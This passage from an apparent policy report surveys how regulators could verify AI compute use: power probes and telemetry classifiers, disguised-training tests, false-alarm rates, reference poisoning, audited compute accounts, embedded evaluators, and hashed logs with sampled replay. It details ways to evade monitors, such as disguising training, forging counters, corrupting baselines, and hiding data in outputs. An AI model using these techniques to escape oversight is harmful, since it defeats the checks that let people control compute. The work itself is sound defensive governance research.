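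The other sensors depend on cameras and seals, even though these reveal nothing about computing themselves. A meter reading means little if the regulator doesn't know which chips it covers. Baker and colleagues suggest using video and hard-to-forge identification marks to support records of where chips have been. They would put the sensors in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect a random sample.

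An operator may worry that the regulator's sensors contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose having both sides agree on one simple design, letting the operator scan the devices, and limiting the data that leaves the site. More detailed sensing costs more. To keep errors small, a regulator might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

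### Tests of workload classification

Rahman and Tajdari tested the cheapest approach by reading nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Over 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the short recording windows that contained no training. It also worked on types of GPU it had not been trained on, with at least 99.4 percent accuracy on each.

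Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. It still detected at least 99.6 percent of the training when new disguises were used on several GPUs at once. Its lowest detection rates, 43 to 87 percent, were for single-GPU disguises that they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version. The multi-GPU result is encouraging for a regulator that cares about large runs, although the biggest machines tested had only eight GPUs.

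These results all assume that the counter readings are genuine. A cloud company can use the readings to check its customers because they don't control the machines. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone who controls the host computer, as an operator under inspection does, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore require signed data, secure monitoring software and a protected way to read the counters. Monfared and colleagues explore another option, sending a chip calculations at random times and measuring how quickly it answers, since a chip busy with other work should take longer. The calculations use power and computing time, and the results indicate activity but don't prove it.

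A probe outside the chip does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then recorded 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. An improved classifier detected at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the disguises, even when it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule based on the dip in power during parameter updates. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

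The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier worked almost as well with a small fraction of them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the designs and even the weights of AI models. A regulator should therefore record at the lowest rate that works.

Building-level evidence comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a data center where one large job, either training or inference, used 90 percent of the power for AI work and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so they used a method that follows a slowly changing frequency. It detected at least 96 percent of training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a large training run. With modest drift, a method designed for a fixed frequency detected only 59 percent.

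Detection depended heavily on the meter's speed. It fell to about a third when the meter took one reading a second or averaged its readings over a second. A utility meter that reports every few minutes would be useless for this purpose. Batteries that smooth a data center's demand to protect the grid could also erase the signal, so the regulator would want its meter between the batteries and the chips.

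In the same simulation, most disguises barely reduced detection. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but after a day of observation the method had detected 87 percent of those runs. When the researchers tried that disguise on a small model, training needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. It is still unknown whether large models would need as much extra compute, and whether real inference resembles the simulated inference.

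### What the signals miss about quantity

Power is much better at identifying the kind of work than at measuring the amount. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values that it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. An inspector has to accept any reading that honest work could explain. If E is the energy that the declared work might need, the uncertainty in E leaves room for hidden work. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, the largest share of a cluster's capacity that could go unnoticed is

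h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₂

where h is the share of capacity in declared use, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. As an invented example, let h be 0.5, r₁ 1.2, r₀ 0.8 and r₂ 0.5. The hidden share could then reach 0.4, or 40 percent of the cluster's capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. In a test, they hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity.

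Suppose the same shares held for the invented developer's 10,000 H100s, which could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A share of 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the EU threshold, while 0.059 would be 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half of it. With 100,000 chips, even a share of 0.059 would be enough for four runs at the threshold.

At sites that are allowed to train, even when a sensor correctly reports "training", the regulator can't tell whether it has detected the declared run or another one beside it. The physical categories also don't match the legal ones. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data toward training compute, but generating text is inference, and even a perfect classifier would label it as inference.

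### A detector that knows only permitted work

Classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trains a detector on permitted work and has it flag everything else.

The experiment used one H200, with a current probe on its auxiliary power cable, and a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs, covering idle time, inference, undisguised training, training disguised in five ways and work unrelated to AI. The detector learned only from recordings of decode, prefill and idle time, and scored each five-second window by how much it differed from them. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in separate recordings of permitted work exceeded it.

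The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by any of the five disguises. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings he had set aside. An alarm began when the detector flagged three of five overlapping windows. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

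Some details weaken the result. For 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted them as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes in those recordings, and he calculated the median delay from the other episodes. The 99.9 percent figure comes from recordings he used during development, although the detector never learned from the training in them. The margin was also thin, and a few windows of ordinary decode scored higher than the lowest-scoring window of hidden training.

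The results may not hold for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the test model and train on thousands of GPUs. A company may also serve dozens of models to unpredictable numbers of users, and the recordings must include every permitted workload. Kimpson didn't test one probe on several GPUs, or an operator that adapted its disguise to the detector.

An alarm means only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during ordinary scientific computing, which was correct because nobody had declared that work. A regulator therefore has to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

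### From one alarm to 11,400 an hour

A regulator that put this monitor on each of 100,000 GPUs, and saw the same rate of false alarms, would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

If each took ten minutes to resolve, 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times, and almost all of them would be investigating false alarms.

The rate is based on a single alarm, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour at 100,000 GPUs. That alarm also came during 8.35 hours of idle time. The monitor ran during only 0.475 hours of declared inference and raised no alarm, which, by Kimpson's calculation, is still compatible with up to 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy GPUs would produce 630,000 alarms an hour. The experiment was too short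 to show whether the system would be workable.

A regulator looking for large runs can ignore most isolated alarms. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the EU threshold, so a run that matters will normally use many chips. Suppose the regulator divides the 100,000 GPUs into groups of 1,000 that share a network, and investigates only when at least ten GPUs in a group raise an alarm within the same ten seconds. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a group would average 0.32 false alarms in ten seconds. Chance alone would trigger the rule about once in 1,600 years across the whole site, while a training run that started on hundreds of chips together should trigger it at once.

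That calculation assumes the GPUs raise false alarms independently. They often won't, because a software update or a newly released model could change the current in thousands of chips at once. An experiment on a single GPU can't measure how often this happens, so a regulator would need a trial on a real cluster, preferably lasting through several software updates.

Longer observation also helps, because evidence from many windows can be combined. In the building-level simulation, a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day from each meter if each window were judged separately. Kimpson and colleagues instead used the scores of 5,000 windows that contained no large training run to estimate, for each new window, the probability p that such a window would score at least as high. They converted each p to a weight of 1 ÷ (2√p), multiplied the weights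 together, and raised an alarm when the product reached 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five of them in a row are enough to raise an alarm (5⁵ = 3,125). A window with p above 0.25 has a weight below 1 and reduces the product.

This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, a regulator using it on 100 meters, restarted daily, would expect roughly one false alarm a week. It caught only 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour, but slower detection is acceptable for a run that lasts weeks. The false-alarm guarantee requires that a false alarm in one window doesn't make another more likely in the next. An unusual but legitimate job at a real site might last all day and break that assumption.

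Follow-up checks can reduce the remaining false alarms. If a second sensor wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of them, 11,400 an hour would become 114. The second sensor should measure something different, such as network traffic, because another current probe would probably react to the same harmless change. Each extra check also loses some real violations. If the second sensor confirms 95 percent of the violations the first one caught, the regulator will dismiss the other 5 percent. The cheapest follow-up may be to ask the operator what the chips were doing and compare the answer with its workload logs.

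### When the reference recording is wrong

A detector of this kind is only as good as its reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. Kimpson damaged the reference to see whether a regulator would notice.

When the reference included no idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. This made the monitor useless, but nobody could have overlooked the failure. An inspector would see that the reference was incomplete and record the missing work.

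Other errors in the reference could not be seen from the monitor's alarms. One part of the reference defined normal activity for the detector, and the other set the alarm threshold. When idle time was missing from the first part but present in the second, the threshold rose enough that both idle time and hidden training could pass. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. An honest mistake could cause this. An incomplete reference therefore fails visibly only if nothing else has raised the threshold.

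An operator could also corrupt the reference by training while the regulator was recording. Once training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hardest-to-detect disguised run. It still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a regulator that tested it with an undisguised run would have concluded that it worked.

Kimpson recommends that the regulator control the recording sessions and test the monitor with known training that resembles permitted work as closely as possible. He also recommends recording on several days. In a rough check, a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

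Continuous monitoring can miss violations if its reference data is wrong, just as it can if its opening inventory is wrong, because any violation recorded in the reference becomes part of the baseline for normal activity. Suppose a regulator accepts an old declaration that a cluster only serves users, records a week of its activity as the reference and stops examining the past. If the operator was secretly training a model on the cluster that week, the monitor may fail to flag the same activity for years. The building-level meter has a similar weakness, because the regulator needs data known to be free of undeclared training to set its threshold.

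A regulator with little time for past records should therefore spend much of it on the recording period. It could check the operator's logs, the staff's accounts and the network traffic far more thoroughly for those few days than for a whole year. It would have to repeat some of this work whenever a new model or new software changed the electrical current the data center draws. It would also have to keep the earlier recordings so that it could look for unexplained differences.

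## Regular compute reports and the auditors who check them

A power meter can show that a cluster is training a model, but not which model or on whose instructions. The developer's records contain that information, and a regulator could ask for them every two weeks instead of reviewing them years later. Frequent audited reports fall between occasional checks of the past and live sensing. If the records are complete, they cover every hour, but the regulator learns about events days or weeks afterwards.

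Reporting delays matter more for larger clusters. A prompt report could arrive before a secret run on 10,000 H100s reached the EU threshold, but a run on 100,000 could finish before the next report was due. The auditor could still investigate that run while the evidence was recent.

### From a job log to a published report

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures". Its members want companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and they see these disclosures as the first step. A regulator without that aim could also use the disclosures to check declarations.

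*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one chip for one hour). An entry for a research job would list its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. It would also link to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or AI agents the job started. An entry for inference would list the model, the number of tokens and the account behind the request, and include a transcript unless the customer's terms forbid keeping one. For customers' requests, the company would also record whether the results feed into training.

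The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the workloads using both AI and human judgement. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers any research computing that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes training, experiments on algorithms and data generation. The company estimates idle time separately, counting spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet switched on.

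In Dean and Larsen's example of a finished report, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the compute, serving customers 19 percent, safeguards against misuse 4 percent, other research 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. The remaining 2 percent also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so it counts toward capabilities.

The company might publish a compute report every two weeks, which a third-party auditor would verify. The report would include the company's conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later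 in financial disclosures or under dedicated regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, though executives might still lie, and employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

### Balancing a fortnight's chip-hours

Before judging any of the categories, an auditor can apply Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting to the fortnight. The chip-hours available must equal the hours logged plus the hours idle. Suppose a developer owns 60,000 H100s and 16,000 newer chips, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) That makes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and in 14 days they provide

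100,000 × 336 hours = 33.6 million H100-equivalent hours

| Entry | Million H100-equivalent hours | Share of available hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 15.1 | 45% |
| Serving customers | 10.1 | 30% |
| Safeguards | 1.7 | 5% |
| Other research | 1.3 | 4% |
| Idle | 3.4 | 10% |
| Total accounted for | 31.6 | 94% |
| Unexplained | 2.0 | 6% |

The missing 2.0 million hours equal about 6,000 H100s running for the whole fortnight. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so a secret job of that size would pass the EU threshold in about seven weeks.

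The explanation may be harmless. If 2,400 of the newer chips had arrived but were still switched off, and the company forgot to list them as idle, they would account for the whole remainder. The auditor can check the delivery notes, visit the racks and read the power meter. If the racks drew full power, somebody was running a job without logging it. A remainder that recurs every fortnight deserves more attention than one that appears once, because a large run on a small part of the cluster takes many weeks.

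A company could also remove the remainder by reporting it as idle time, which would raise the idle total from 3.4 to 5.4 million hours. Idle chips produce no job records for an auditor to check, so the auditor would need power readings here too.

The conversion to H100-equivalents can distort the shares even if every log entry is true. Suppose the newer chips are used only for capabilities research and are actually worth 3 H100s each. If the auditor counts them as 2.5, they make up 40 percent of the company's capacity instead of 44 percent. The auditor should therefore balance the hours for each type of chip separately before converting them.

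Compute accounts can balance perfectly even if a company logs research as customer service or leaves a cluster out of its inventory. Chip-hours, like a cloud company's invoices, give only an upper limit on the number of operations in a run.

### Why limits on development need these accounts

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on this kind of accounting, including limits that never mention compute. A government might make companies wait before using a new model internally, or require approval before a training run. A company could break either rule on chips that nobody was checking, at a known or hidden site. It could also evade rules on safeguards by turning the safeguards off on hidden compute.

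Lifland wants the accounts to cover research as well as large training runs. If a government delays the runs but lets companies keep improving their methods, the improvements accumulate, and AI could advance suddenly when the runs resume. Other companies or countries could also steal the unused methods.

He says he has medium confidence in these arguments. They are convincing for limits on what a company does internally, but less so for rules about releasing models. A government can test a model before its release, or ban the release of untested ones, without knowing what the company's other chips were doing.

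Some support comes from people less committed to slowing AI down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. But they would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research if automated AI research became dangerous enough to justify it. To tell whether companies had done so, a government would need some account of where their compute went.

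### An error of 6 percent

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This estimate is a forecast based on their reasoning about how well the proposed measures would work, not an error rate that auditors have measured.

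Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on what the regulator wants to know. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 66 percent in their example of an uncapped company, so the cap would have most of its intended effect.

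The same error is much more serious for a regulator looking for a single undeclared run. It would be as large as the unexplained remainder in the hypothetical two-week example, which is enough compute for a run above the EU threshold every seven weeks. A larger company could hide proportionally more.

### Disputed labels, cost, secrets and fees

Classifying research is the most obvious source of disputes, and Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they can't define capabilities research precisely. In an earlier post, *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and suggests a way to avoid separating them. Companies would publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the computing but share the benefits with its competitors.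 However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

A regulator that only wants to check training declarations can avoid much of this dispute, because establishing that a job trained a model is easier than deciding whether the job was for safety.

The cost will depend on how much of the classification people have to do. If a developer ran 20,000 jobs in two weeks and a person took ten minutes to review each, the work would require about 42 full-time reviewers. AI classifiers could do most of it more cheaply, but someone would have to check their decisions. A company that chose its own classifier could pick one that tended to label research as something else.

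Companies will also object to revealing the figures. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Lifland would prefer public reports but considers verification more important, so a regulator could receive the full figures in confidence and publish less detail. Customer privacy also limits what auditors can check. If the company keeps no transcript of an exchange, an auditor has to rely on account and payment records to determine whether a supposed customer was really doing research for the company.

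An auditor that depends on a company for its income may hesitate to challenge it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs in auditing and the industry. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees listed companies' auditors, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

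### Levels of assurance

An auditor's approval means little unless readers know how much evidence the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-bounded audit of one system to continuous verification that a dishonest company could not defeat. Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include model internals, the training process, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

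At AAL-1, the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. It requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 it can rule out any deception large enough to matter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible yet.

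In the invented two-week example, an AAL-1 auditor might receive the table and some supporting files that the company selected. An AAL-2 auditor could search the database and question the engineers about entries it chose itself. An auditor at the highest level would need evidence that the company could not forge, perhaps from sealed meters covering every chip.

This makes the 6 percent estimate look optimistic, since it assumes a company with strong reasons to cheat. The two positions are compatible, because counting chip-hours is a narrower task than verifying all of a company's safety claims, and a 6 percent error still leaves room for some deception. But a regulator would be wise to test the estimate in a trial before relying on it.

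Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A finding about compute might lapse when the company receives more chips. The auditors would check fast-changing things automatically, review major changes as they happen, and periodically examine slower-changing things, such as governance, in depth.

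### What auditors do in finance

Financial auditors have some experience of combining periodic checks with continuous monitoring. In a traditional annual audit, they examine a sample of transactions months after the event. Continuous auditing uses software to test transactions as the company records them and to flag duplicate payments, unusual amounts or missing approvals.

Continuous auditing can find errors sooner. If an error is equally likely on any day, the end of the financial year is six months away on average, while the end of a fortnight is only a week away. It is harder to establish whether continuous auditing finds more errors or fraud. Companies usually choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have kept better books, so a simple comparison with other companies isn't enough to tell. Software that compares the ledger only with itself can also miss the same frauds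 as an annual audit of that ledger, because false entries may all agree.

Financial auditors can compare a company's books with its bank's and suppliers' records of the same payments. When a developer trains a model in its own data center, no customer or supplier has a matching record of the job for a compute auditor to check. The electricity company's readings are only a rough substitute. Checking the developer's logs more often won't make up for the missing outside records, so the auditor also needs sensors or the ability to repeat some of the training.

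### Evaluators inside the companies

The audits of AI companies that have begun focus more on safety than on compute. In a September 2026 essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed its stated practices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Later that month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

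NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that developers and evaluators agree that current tests can't ensure AI systems always behave as people intend. An auditor checking that reported chip-hours add up has an easier question to answer, but needs much of the same access as an evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

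On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their failures. Clubic reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence. They also generally can't see the design of the models, because they may work for other companies too. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

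Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people will struggle to read everything they receive. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

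In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, such disputes are a problem for auditors who rely on interviews, because other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

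On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

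In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms give less access than Altman promised. His later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar criticism of the whole industry and attributes the shortfall partly to the expense and inconvenience of protecting intellectual property.

OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment (whether models follow their developers' intentions) and safeguards, and METR can report on risks, incidents and practices at Anthropic, but none of these arrangements is an audit of compute. Still, people who already work inside a company could do much of what a fortnightly account requires, such as searching the job database and asking an engineer about a missing entry. They would need a clear mandate and enough time, since Apollo's four months are shorter than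 some training runs.

A legal duty would also stop companies from withdrawing access when an assessment became inconvenient. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei called for US federal law to require independent audits and embedded evaluators.

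## Re-running recorded work and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who searches a developer's job database is reading what the developer wrote. The entries are better evidence if the developer can't change them later and somebody can re-run the recorded work and get the same output. Several designs from 2026 aim to provide both at declared data centers, and some would replace the re-run with a mathematical proof.

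### How a log becomes evidence

Most of these designs start with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the cables between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that is typically 32 bytes long however much data goes in. Nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. The operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier, which could be a regulator or a rival government under a treaty, receives only the hashes, and it records when they arrive.

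Months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the records behind them. The operator can't hand over invented records, because their hashes wouldn't match. The operator loads the real records into a secure computer, which repeats the work, for instance by giving the recorded prompts to the declared model and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya summarizes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

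A verifier therefore doesn't have to choose entirely between monitoring the present and checking the past. The tap records continuously, and the verifier can wait to check the records until it has the staff or a reason for suspicion. An ordinary log becomes harder to check as other evidence disappears, but a hashed record can be checked as well after three years as after three days, provided the operator still has it. A hash can't restore deleted data, so the rules should treat a missing record as a failed check. The storage required is substantial but manageable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token sent to a customer takes about 200 bytes, so a hypothetical data center that sends a million tokens a second would have to store about 6 petabytes a year.

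A tap on the outside cables doesn't cover the backend network, so an operator could still train a model secretly inside the building. But the operator would have difficulty using the model elsewhere, because every outgoing message has to match a declared computation, and a file of model weights would not. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device stops results from leaving but doesn't directly prevent the work, and they plan further taps for the backend.

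The device also has to stop each side from abusing it. An operator might hide information in parts of a message that no re-run could predict, so the device overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides generate together. The verifier might smuggle out secrets, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre shows the operator everything the verifier receives. Neither side has to trust a chip the other made, but both have to trust the guards and cameras that make sure no other cable leaves the building.

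*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement and measures how much of each output a permitted computation fails to predict. Suppose a re-run leaves 0.3 bits unexplained in each token. At a million tokens a second, an operator could hide at most about 37 kilobytes a second in its answers. It would need ten months to send out a terabyte of model weights, but could send a short description of a new training method in a second.

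### How many samples are enough

Replaying everything would need a second data center, so all these designs rely on samples. If violations make up a fraction f of the recorded work, a randomly chosen piece is innocent with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent checks find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 1 percent, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With f at 0.1 percent, the same chance takes 2,995 checks. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 299 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

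The fraction that matters depends on cluster size, because a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP uses a smaller share of a large cluster's annual compute. The table assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of peak speed and that the verifier wants a 95 percent chance of catching one hidden run of that size.

| Cluster | Share of the year's chip time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 7.9% | 37 |
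| 100,000 H100s | 0.79% | About 380 |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 0.079% | About 3,800 |

These small numbers depend on three assumptions: random choice, a complete record and a reliable test.

The verifier has to select entries at random, with each entry's chance proportional to its chip time. If one entry covers a month of training and 100,000 others each cover a single prompt, giving every entry an equal chance would almost never select the training. The operator also must not influence the choice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that if no verifier is present and a calculation on the committed record selects the samples, a dishonest operator could alter the record and try again until the selection suited it. Even when half of the work is bad, Song requires 315 samples to withstand up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts. A verifier who chose at random after the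 commitment would need only five for a 97 percent chance of detection.

Re-running samples of recorded work, however many, cannot reveal work missing from the record. A power meter can show that chips were busy during a period when the record is empty.

The test may also be wrong. If a re-run exposes only half of the violations it checks, 598 checks are needed instead of 299. False alarms are as much of a problem. If 0.1 percent of honest records fail for technical reasons, an honest operator has a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of 299 checks.

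### Getting the same answer twice

A re-run can fail to match an honest record because chips round their numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip was handling at once. These small differences build up until the model picks a different word. A dishonest operator could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding.

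*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes much of this excuse when the work is inference. The operator records one extra whole number for each pass through the model, the number of requests in the batch. In the experiments, fixing that number and the other conditions made it possible to predict the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100), so the check becomes pass or fail. Some failures will still be innocent, and Cankaya wants extensive testing to learn what usually causes them, followed by an agreed procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

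Training is harder to replay because the verifier can begin only at a saved checkpoint, so the spacing of checkpoints determines how much training each check must repeat. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, each checkpoint would take 810 gigabytes. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, it would need 0.8 petabytes of storage, but 299 random checks would repeat about a quarter of the run. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same checks would repeat only 0.3 percent of the run, or about three days on 1,000 H100s, but the checkpoints would fill 81 petabytes. These storage figures count only the parameters, and restarting training needs other stored data too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the replay of logged training segments as still requiring research and development.

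### Whose hardware does the replay

The verifier can establish exactly which program ran on hardware it trusts. It can then inspect the code, compare the model with a list of approved ones, and judge whether the program trains a model or serves one. No general test can classify every possible program, so this judgement isn't automatic, and the verifier may have to insist on simple, readable programs.

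This exposes the operator's secrets, since its code, weights and customers' conversations all pass through a machine that someone else built. Limiting the speed of the machine's outgoing connection protects large secrets better than small ones. At 1 kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while 10 kilobytes describing a better training method would take 80 seconds.

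When recorded work is re-run on hardware that the operator trusts, the secrets stay on that hardware. The verifier sees only that the hashes of the inputs and outputs match those from the tap. It learns that some program turned the inputs into the outputs, but not which program, and that program might have been training a model.

Cankaya tries to avoid the choice by proposing to run the replay in an isolated room, repeat it on several machines from different makers, and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. This could protect the operator's secrets while letting the verifier rely on the answer. He also wants records that identify every pass through a model, because he considers totals such as training FLOP too coarse to reveal a forbidden use. A regulator that only wants to check compute declarations could use less detailed records, which would expose less of the operator's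 information.

### Ruling out training by the size of each task

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a way to rule out large training runs without reading the program. They argue that frontier training, unlike inference, cannot be split into small, separate tasks. The operator first commits to a frozen copy of its model and code. Every later output must then be reproducible from that copy with a small input and a limited amount of computation.

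A limit set well above honest requests would still be far below what training needs. As an illustration, a very long request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input and far exceeds any limit on computation that suits a single request. An operator could divide the training into steps small enough to pass, but each step depends on parameters updated in the previous step, which the frozen copy doesn't contain. For a model with a trillion parameters, the changing data comes to 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the long request.

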